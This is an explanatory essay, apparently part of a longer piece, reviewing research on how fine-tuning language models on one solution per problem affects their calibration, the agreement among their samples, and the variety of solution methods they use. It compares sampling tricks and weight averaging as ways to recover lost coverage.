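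The most serious risk is presenting a failure as a solution. In a stream of search, the text marks each dead end as a failure and the search moves on. Yu et al. and Chandra et al. used wrong traces that end by stating a wrong answer as if it were right, and the SFT loss trains the model to reproduce that statement too. A trace that ends with 14 rabbits teaches the model to give that answer. If the trace goes on to count 68 legs and start again, it also teaches the model to detect the mistake.

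## What happens to the model's confidence

A wrong answer to the rabbit problem does less harm when the model's confidence in it is low, because a reader then knows to check it. Training on one surviving solution per problem could remove that warning, since the solution often doesn't show how close the writer came to doing something else. Researchers use "confidence" to mean at least three things, and training can affect each differently.

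### Three kinds of confidence

**Next-step probability** is the probability a model gives to the token it writes next. To test it, researchers collect many steps to which the model gave, say, 80%, and check whether about 80% were right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) report in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models usually do well on this test.

**Sample agreement** is the share of repeated attempts that end in the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. If "Paris" and "It's Paris" together make up 70% of the samples, the confidence is 70%. The most common answer should then be right for 70% of all questions with that much agreement.

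**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), models chose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%).

A common summary of all three is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort n answers into bins by confidence and compute

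ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 26 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model was overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but both gaps count as errors.

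A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model got 71 of the 100 answers right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had given 71% confidence for every answer. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

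Token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers both measure a model's confidence, but their calibration can change in opposite directions. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared models answering questions about images with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made token probabilities less well calibrated in most cases, but it improved the calibration of sample agreement in all sixteen.

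### Reading the probability at a fork

Nguyen and colleagues measured next-step probability at the fork in their graph puzzle. They gave the trained model a problem followed by the words that open every forward solution, up to the number of the first step. The next token names a variable, which shows which branch the model is about to take, and the token's probability measures the model's confidence in that branch.

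This probability rose sharply over the training epochs. By the last epoch, it was high whether the model chose the right branch or the wrong one. Chen and colleagues had found a similar rise in a model trained to give bare answers, many of them wrong.

A model that puts 99% on its chosen branch but is right half the time has a calibration error of 0.49 at the fork. A model that gives each branch 50% is also right half the time, but its error is zero. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the probabilities without calculating a calibration error, so the actual size of the mismatch is unclear. They also did not report this probe for the models trained with a rationale, which would have shown whether the rationale makes confidence follow correctness.

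The prose-and-code experiment does not show overconfidence in the same sense. If a model answers a question in code 95% of the time, that figure measures how often it uses code, not how likely code is to give the right answer. If both styles work, favoring one causes no errors. Showing miscalibration would require comparing how often the model uses each style with how often that style succeeds.

### What one recorded choice cannot show

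In theory, SFT should produce good calibration because minimising cross-entropy brings a model's probabilities close to the frequencies in its training data, as Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong*.

With one solution per problem, the data do not show how often the teacher uses each opening on any single problem. Suppose a teacher opens the rabbit problem with equations in 60% of its attempts and with the supposition in the rest. The one stored attempt uses one or the other, so that opening appears to have a frequency of 100%. If it uses equations, it could also have come from a teacher that always does. Sixteen stored attempts, split about ten to six, would show that the teacher uses both openings. The model can estimate the missing frequency from similar problems, but only until it memorises which opening goes with each problem.

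Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation for calibration in base models has the same limit. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but only 60% accurate, lowering its confidence would reduce its loss on new text, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. Training on a dataset the model has memorised doesn't correct its confidence in this way.

A correctness filter also hides how often the teacher failed, so a problem the teacher always solves can look the same as one it rarely solves. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes a method that keeps this information by sampling ten traces per question from the model and training the model to state the share that were right. If seven of ten attempts at the rabbit problem gave the correct answer, 8, the target would be 70%.

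Xie and colleagues also improved calibration with SFT. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on seven tasks, using the model's own correct traces for mathematics and trivia. They also trained it to judge whether a given answer was correct, and used the probability it assigned to "Yes" as its confidence for those two subjects. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Training on the same data with GRPO or DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. But the self-evaluation examples gave the model direct practice in judging answers, which a dataset of worked solutions does not provide.

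### Sixteen votes for one answer

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that mistaken lines of reasoning tend to reach different answers, which is why people often treat agreement among samples as evidence that an answer is right. But if sixteen attempts at the rabbit problem all divide 56 by 4, they will agree on 14 whether or not that is correct.

Suppose a method gives the right answer on 80% of problems and leads every attempt to the same wrong answer on the other 20%. If a model always uses this method and attempts each problem 16 times, its 16 answers will match on every problem. They will be right 80% of the time, the same as a single attempt, so the last 15 attempts add no information.

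Suppose a second model makes eight attempts with that method and eight with another equally reliable method that fails independently. When both methods fail, they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. All 16 attempts agree on 0.8² + 0.2² × 0.1, or 64.4%, of problems, and the shared answer is right on 0.64/0.644, or 99.4%, of those. On the remaining problems the vote splits eight to eight, so the user can see that something is wrong.

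If the second model breaks ties at random, both models are right on 80% of problems. But if sample agreement is the measure of confidence, the first model's ECE is 0.20 and the second's is about 0.02. Losing a method can therefore make a unanimous vote much less reliable without changing accuracy.

The benefit depends on the methods failing independently. If misreading the question leads both methods to the same wrong answer, 16 matching answers are again no better than one. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a program reads off a model's answer several times during a single trace. These answers come from mostly the same reasoning, so they tend to be wrong together.

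Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Each made eight attempts at 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

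However, reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right, from 37% to 14% on average, so voting had fewer chances to go wrong. Althoubi compared final answers rather than methods, and did not compare models before and after training. The result therefore shows that errors can cluster, but not that training on single-solution data causes the clustering.

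When a model's most likely answer is wrong, sampling more answers and taking a majority vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this on hard science problems. It also finds that agreement among a few samples does not reliably show which problems are unsuitable for voting.

### Agreement after training on traces

Sample agreement can be badly calibrated even before any reasoning SFT. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so when they reasoned step by step. They argue that calibration requires a model to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up at each answer, which is hard when the answer depends on working still to come. Someone who compares a base model's short answers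 with a fine-tuned model's long ones could therefore mistake an effect of writing out the reasoning for an effect of the training data.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, compared an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after supervised fine-tuning. They trained it for three epochs on 20,356 teacher traces, two for each of 10,178 medical exam questions. On new questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.096 to 0.034, and the accuracy of a vote among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. The paper doesn't define the confidence used to calculate ECE, but it is probably the share of attempts that gave the winning answer.

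The model also became less committed to an answer before it wrote any reasoning. At that point, the average probability of the option it would eventually choose fell from 0.75 before training to 0.64 afterwards. The opposite happened at the fork in the graph puzzle. Possible reasons for the difference are that each question here had two traces, training was shorter, and the model began with much more relevant knowledge.

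Training improved the calibration of the answers but increased factual errors in the reasoning. A language model flagged factual errors in 30.6% of the reasoning steps before training and 50.3% after. Two clinical experts who labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had produced them also found more errors after training. Agreement on an answer can therefore become a better sign that the answer is correct while the written justification becomes less reliable.

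### Stated confidence

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated confidence of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the standard instruction-tuned version and DeepSeek's distilled version, which was trained mainly on long reasoning traces.

| Test | Accuracy, instruction-tuned | Accuracy, distilled | ECE, instruction-tuned | ECE, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
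| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.7% | 65.7% | 0.752 | 0.240 |
| GPQA (science) | 39.4% | 62.6% | 0.411 | 0.217 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 31.2% | 48.1% | 0.446 | 0.352 |
| LiveBench (reasoning) | 42.7% | 73.3% | 0.472 | 0.152 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0.623 | 0.702 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 35.2% | 36.3% | 0.438 | 0.483 |

The distilled model was better calibrated than the instruction-tuned model on all four reasoning tests, mostly because it was more accurate. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus their expected calibration error (ECE). On the AIME, that gives an average confidence of about 85% for the instruction-tuned model and 90% for the distilled one, which was right far more often. The distilled model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.60 to 0.80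 on GPQA.

Calibration got worse on the two tests of factual knowledge. The distilled model also declined to answer only 76 questions, compared with 2,492 for the instruction-tuned model. *AbstentionBench* (2025) similarly reports that a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was worse than its instruction-tuned counterpart at recognising when it should not answer.

Yoon and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. One of these pairs is also in the table. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that pair had nearly equal accuracy (71.8% and 72.7%), so higher accuracy can't explain why the ECE was 0.129 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.042 for the distilled one.

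The two studies' findings on factual questions can both be true. The distilled model rarely stated a confidence below 55%. This does little harm on TriviaQA, where it was right 73% of the time, but makes it severely overconfident on SimpleQA, where it was right 7% of the time.

To look for the source of the improvement, Yoon and colleagues had a language model remove the alternatives and backtracking from the distilled model's traces, keeping only the steps that supported the final answer. The distilled model then read the shortened traces and stated its confidence again. Accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed, but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about as high as with no reasoning (0.150).

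Rejected branches within a trace, which a clean solution leaves out, therefore seem to help a model judge its own answer. But the researchers removed these branches when testing the model, not from its training data. Ordinary models also became better calibrated after seeing just three example traces with alternatives and backtracking, so some of the benefit may come from writing out those steps rather than from SFT.

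### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained models on different numbers of solutions to the same problems. Jiang and colleagues used two traces per question throughout, and the studies of stated confidence used finished models whose training differed in many ways. *Thinking Out Loud* compared two models derived from the same base model, rather than one model before and after training.

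Ordinary SFT can make a model's confidence scores better or worse. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, and found that SFT made the scores significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in 43. With the number of training steps held constant, changing the number of examples made a significant difference in 13.

The link between single-solution data and overconfidence has therefore been observed in the graph puzzle but only inferred elsewhere. Researchers could test it directly by training one model on 16 solutions to each of 1,000 problems and another on one solution to each of 16,000, using the same teacher and mix of topics. If a lack of alternative solutions causes overconfidence, the second model's attempts at a problem should agree with each other more often than its accuracy justifies, and this gap should grow as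 the model memorises the training set.

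## Are the other methods lost or only suppressed?

A model that solves the rabbit problem with equations every time may have lost the ability to start from the supposition, or it may still be able to but almost never do so. The difference matters because someone who already has such a model might recover a suppressed method by changing how they sample from it, but would need to train it further to recover a lost one.

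Nguyen and colleagues argue that the alternatives survive fine-tuning and that a change in sampling can recover them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos and colleagues found that an Olmo 3 model lost most of its variety during SFT. They conclude that the loss is in the model's weights (its learned parameters) and that changes at the sampling stage alone cannot repair it. The two positions overlap, because the weights determine every probability the model gives, so a method can be suppressed only if the weights make it unlikely. They differ on whether sampling can still recover the method without ruining the answers.

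### A different first word

Nguyen and colleagues tested the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. DeepSeek trained these models on a mix of R1's traces, which backtrack and check, and direct solutions from an ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3. The researchers forced a model to begin its reasoning with a particular word, then let it continue as usual.

Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently produced long traces with a lot of checking, while a word like "To" produced short, direct ones. Across GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of the AIME, the opening word changed accuracy by as much as 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8. The longer traces were usually more accurate.

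On easier or stranger questions, the models often chose the wrong style. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model took the direct approach when asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6. It correctly found that 6 + 5 is 4 with 1 to carry, but then dropped the 4 and answered 116. When the researchers made it start with "Okay", it converted both numbers to base 10 (48 + 35 = 83), converted the sum back to 146, and confirmed this by adding the digits directly. On such questions, forcing the longer style raised accuracy by up to 60%.

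Too much reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered Athens when it was asked for the capital of Greece and had to start with "The". When it had to start with "Okay", it first named Athens, then brought up Thessaloniki, alternated between the two for several paragraphs and settled on Thessaloniki. On such questions, the models' default style was closer to the long one, although the short one was more accurate.

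These models can still produce both styles, and one word is enough to switch between them, much as Jia and colleagues' reserved start tokens selected different kinds of trace. But DeepSeek had trained the models on both styles, so the experiment does not show that a model would keep a method missing from its fine-tuning data. The styles also differ in how much checking they involve, and a model could use the same method, such as equations, in either.

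### Sampling from eight first tokens

Nguyen and colleagues turned this sensitivity into a sampling method for recovering coverage. For each attempt, they picked one of the model's eight most likely first tokens at random, with equal probability, and let the model write the rest normally. A first token with a probability of 0.5% would appear at least once in 32 ordinary attempts only 15% of the time. If it is among the top eight, the new method raises its probability to 12.5% per attempt, and it would appear at least once in 32 attempts 99% of the time.

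Two small models were fine-tuned on MetaMathQA, a collection of math problems with solutions, and tested on GSM8K. With ordinary sampling, pass@k at larger k rose early in training and then fell. Late in training, it was much higher with first-token sampling than with ordinary sampling.

Any method that makes attempts more random might do the same, so they also compared first-token sampling with a higher temperature. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A token with a 99% chance against a single alternative would have a 95% chance at T = 1.6. First-token sampling adds randomness only at the start, but a higher temperature adds it at every step, including those where the alternative is a mistake. If a solution had 50 steps like that, its chance of containing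 no mistakes would fall from 61% to about 6%.

The table shows pass@8 after different amounts of training.

| Epoch | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, T = 1.3 | Qwen, T = 1.6 | EvoLM, first-token | EvoLM, T = 1.3 | EvoLM, T = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 23% | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| 2 | 74% | 68% | 12% | 41% | 33% | 15% |
| 4 | 75% | 74% | 64% | 47% | 42% | 30% |
| 8 | 73% | 72% | 71% | 48% | 46% | 42% |

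First-token sampling was clearly better after one epoch, but after eight it led sampling at T = 1.3 by only one point with Qwen and two with EvoLM. With 64 attempts, the eighth-epoch Qwen model scored 91% with first-token sampling and 90% at T = 1.3, while the EvoLM model scored 79% and 80%.

This weakens the claim that the first token keeps the model from using other methods. Coverage shrinks late in training, so recovering it matters most then, but first-token sampling has almost no advantage over high-temperature sampling by that point. Its early advantage mostly reflects the errors that a high temperature causes while the model's predictions at each step are still uncertain. Qwen's pass@1 was 36% with first-token sampling and 25% at T = 1.3 after one epoch, but 42% and 41% after eight.

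The evidence is stronger for the broader claim that sampling can recover coverage. With either kind of randomness, the late Qwen model solved about nine in ten problems within 64 attempts, so it had not lost the ability to solve them. But Nguyen and colleagues did not count the methods in these solutions. A new first token could lead the model to the supposition, or to the same equations with another chance to get the arithmetic right.

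### Averaging early and late weights

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, repaired the weights instead. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, for ten epochs on 30,000 examples based on rephrased training problems. During training they sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem and measured variety in three ways:

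- the share of final answers that were different from one another
- the share of solutions with a different sequence of arithmetic operations
- the similarity of the solutions' embeddings.

Variety fell on all three measures as training continued. The second measure comes closest to detecting a change of method, because the equations and the supposition use different calculations on the rabbit problem. The drop therefore involved more than wording, although a solver can also change the sequence of calculations by doing the same ones in another order.

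The repair is simple. Dang and colleagues saved a copy of the model after the first epoch and averaged each of its weights with the corresponding weight in a later copy:

w = ½ w(early) + ½ w(late)

The late copy had higher pass@1 but lower pass@k than the early copy. The averaged model matched or exceeded the late copy's pass@1 and recovered almost all of the lost pass@k. The averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the final copy on MATH500 when the answer was chosen from many attempts by majority vote or a separate scoring model. Raising the unaveraged model's temperature to as high as 1.6 also increased its coverage on GSM8K, but never to the level of the final averaged model.

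They explain the difference with a formula. Let f be the chance that a single attempt at a given problem fails. Across a set of problems,

pass@2 = 1 − (average of f)² − (variance of f)

The variance is high when a model always solves some problems and never solves others, as in Chen and colleagues' two-problem example. For larger k, Dang and colleagues prove an upper limit on pass@k that also falls when either the average failure rate or the variance rises. In their measurements, SFT lowered the average failure rate but raised the variance. A higher temperature raised the average failure rate but lowered the variance, and averaging the weights lowered both.

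The formula describes the improvement but doesn't explain why averaging weights produces it, though a simplified calculation suggests one reason. Suppose that averaging two sets of weights averages the log odds the model gives to each choice, which is only roughly true of real networks. At a fork, if the early copy gives equations 60% and the late copy gives them 99%, the average gives them 92%. The supposition then has an 8% chance, up from 1% in the late copy, and its chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts rises from 8% to 47%. At a routine step where the early copy gives the right token 90% and the late copy gives it 99.9%, the average still gives it 99%. Averaging would therefore make the less likely option more probable where the early copy was undecided, while barely affecting steps that both copies get right.

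Averaging produces a model with both high accuracy and high coverage, so the narrowing is not necessary for high accuracy. This result is weaker evidence that the late copy still contains the missing methods, because half of each averaged weight comes from the early copy, which may be the source of the variety.

Another of their calculations used only the final copy of a small Qwen model. They estimated from sampled solutions how often the model gave each final answer to a problem, then counted the problem as solved if the right answer was among the eight most common. The model solved 87.8% of problems by this standard, but only 73.7% with eight ordinary attempts, and no standard sampling method they tried exceeded 74.4%. The model could evidently still reach many right answers that its ordinary attempts missed because they kept repeating the same few answers. This does not let users find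 those right answers with less computation, since they would need many samples to learn which eight answers are the most common.

Coverage does not seem to return with more training alone. In an earlier workshop paper, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang and colleagues reported that pass@k did not recover during later RL. They also proved that, in a simple case with several equally good options and one bad one, two common RL algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, eventually settle on a single good option. Adding a penalty to REINFORCE for moving away from the starting model preserves the original proportions of the good options but does not even them out. Starting RL from the averaged weights led to a higher pass@1 with less data than starting from either the early or the late copy.

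Most of this evidence comes from small models trained for ten epochs on short problems. Dang and colleagues also fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114K, which has long DeepSeek-R1 traces. On the 2024 AIME, pass@k at 16 and 32 attempts did not fall, but its growth slowed while pass@1 kept rising steadily. Averaging the model's final weights with those from the third epoch still improved both pass@1 and pass@k, though the test has only 30 problems.

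### Starting a method and finishing it

Researchers can tell a lost method from a suppressed one by starting the method for the model and seeing whether the model can finish it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) does this with Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution. It groups the solutions by their first number and operation. For example, a solution that makes 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 can begin with "4 ×", "7 ×", "5 −" or "9 −".

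In one of two three-billion-parameter Qwen models studied during RL, pass@1 rose from 5% to 29% between steps 50 and 275, while the share of all valid solutions the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. Even on problems it solved at both steps, the model no longer found some of its earlier solutions, so the drop did not come only from failing on hard problems.

Zhou and Li then gave the model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and had it write the rest. For groups of solutions that the model rarely started, the late copy's completion rate rose from 1.8% without the opening to 21.2% with it. The second model's rate rose from 10.4% to 18.8%.

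An opening that leads to a solution is also a hint, so comparing the late copies with the earlier ones is more informative. Given the same kind of opening, the first model completed 11.3% at the early point and the second 13.1%. Both models therefore became better at finishing these solutions while becoming less likely to begin them. The alternatives were suppressed in these models, although the late copies still failed about four times in five with the opening supplied.

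Asking for another method in the prompt did not restore the variety. It returned when only the first model's later layers (the later stages through which it processes text) were averaged with their step-50 weights. This increased the share of solutions found by 37% with no loss of pass@1, which suggests that a limited part of the network causes much of the narrowing.

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, found something similar in models that companies had trained to follow instructions. They reset only one block of neighbouring layers to its pretrained weights. They chose the block using requests such as one for a random whole number from 0 to 5, because it is easy to measure whether the answers are valid and evenly spread. The resulting models gave more varied stories, answers to open questions and solutions to GSM8K problems, with little loss of quality. As with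 Dang and colleagues' repair, some of the restored variety may have come from the older weights.

Zhou and Li's experiment is the most direct evidence for suppression, but it concerns RL, where the models trained on their own attempts. A model fine-tuned on one recorded solution per problem could behave differently. An SFT model they tested kept more than twice as much coverage as its RL counterpart.

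### Switching the reasoning off

The main evidence against recovery comes from a test of whether writing out the reasoning causes the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 reasoning models an empty reasoning block, so that they answered at once. If the long traces were pushing every attempt towards the same answer, removing them should have restored some variety.

The table shows results for the final reasoning model. Variety is the average distance in meaning between 16 answers. Quality is accuracy on the mathematics tasks and the win rate against a reference summary on the other two tasks.

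| Task | Variety, base model | Variety, reasoning on | Variety, reasoning off | Quality, on | Quality, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 93% | 75% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 77% | 49% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.122 | 0.089 | 51% | 20% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail (summaries) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |

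In mathematics, switching off the reasoning lowered accuracy by 18 to 31 points and restored no variety. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the narrowing is in the weights and has little to do with the format. The figures support this inference for mathematics.

They also write that removing the reasoning did not restore variety on any type of task, but their own figures contradict this. Variety doubled on TL;DR, coming close to the base model's level, and more than doubled on CNN/DailyMail. The quality of the summaries collapsed at the same time, and some of the added variety probably consists of bad summaries, so this is hardly a successful recovery. Still, the result shows that a change made when sampling can alter how varied the answers are.

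The test does not support the wider conclusion that no change in sampling can repair the loss. Switching off the reasoning removes the steps in which a model could try another method, and does nothing to make it start one. Even if the alternatives were only suppressed, we would not expect this to bring them back. Karouzos and colleagues did not try first-token sampling, and they tested temperature only on the base model. They also note that the reasoning models had not been trained to answer without reasoning.

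### What would decide the question

The two sides also measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues count problems solved at least once, while Karouzos and colleagues measure how much the final answers to a problem differ. On GSM8K, the variety of answers fell by 70% between the base model and the final reasoning model, yet every model in the study solved between 94% and 97% of the problems within 16 attempts.

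Recovering a method could therefore raise one measure and leave the other almost unchanged. Suppose all 16 attempts at the rabbit problem end in 14, and a change in sampling makes one of them use the supposition and reach 8. The problem is now solved, but only 15 of the 120 pairs of answers differ, and even those may share most of their wording, so the average distance barely rises. If the model already solved the problem, bringing back the supposition would not change pass@16 and might not change the final answers either.

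A better experiment would count methods directly. Researchers could collect word problems that both equations and a supposition can solve, then fine-tune one copy of a model on a single method per problem and another copy on both, saving early and late versions of each. On new problems, they would record how often each version starts each method unprompted, and how often it reaches the right answer after a minimal opening such as "Suppose". The opening would have to leave out the idea that makes the method work, because otherwise a right answer wouldn't show that the model already knew the method.

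They would then apply first-token sampling, a higher temperature and the empty reasoning block to the late versions, and count the methods in equal numbers of correct traces. They would also calculate pass@k and the variety of final answers from the same attempts, so that readers could no longer mistake a difference between the measures for a disagreement about the model.

If the neglected method is only suppressed, the late single-method copy should finish a solution that someone has started with that method about as often as the copy trained on both methods. At least one of the sampling changes should also make the method appear more often without much loss of accuracy. If the method is lost, the late copy should finish such solutions less often than the early copy did, and the sampling changes should only produce more mistakes. Averaging the weights could still help in that case, because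 the average includes weights from before the loss.

The answer may depend on the length of the solution. Zhou and Li found that RL narrowed the opening steps most on both Countdown and longer mathematics problems, but on the longer problems models also had trouble finishing unusual solutions. A model might therefore still be able to use the supposition on the rabbit problem but fail to complete a long olympiad proof with an equally neglected method.
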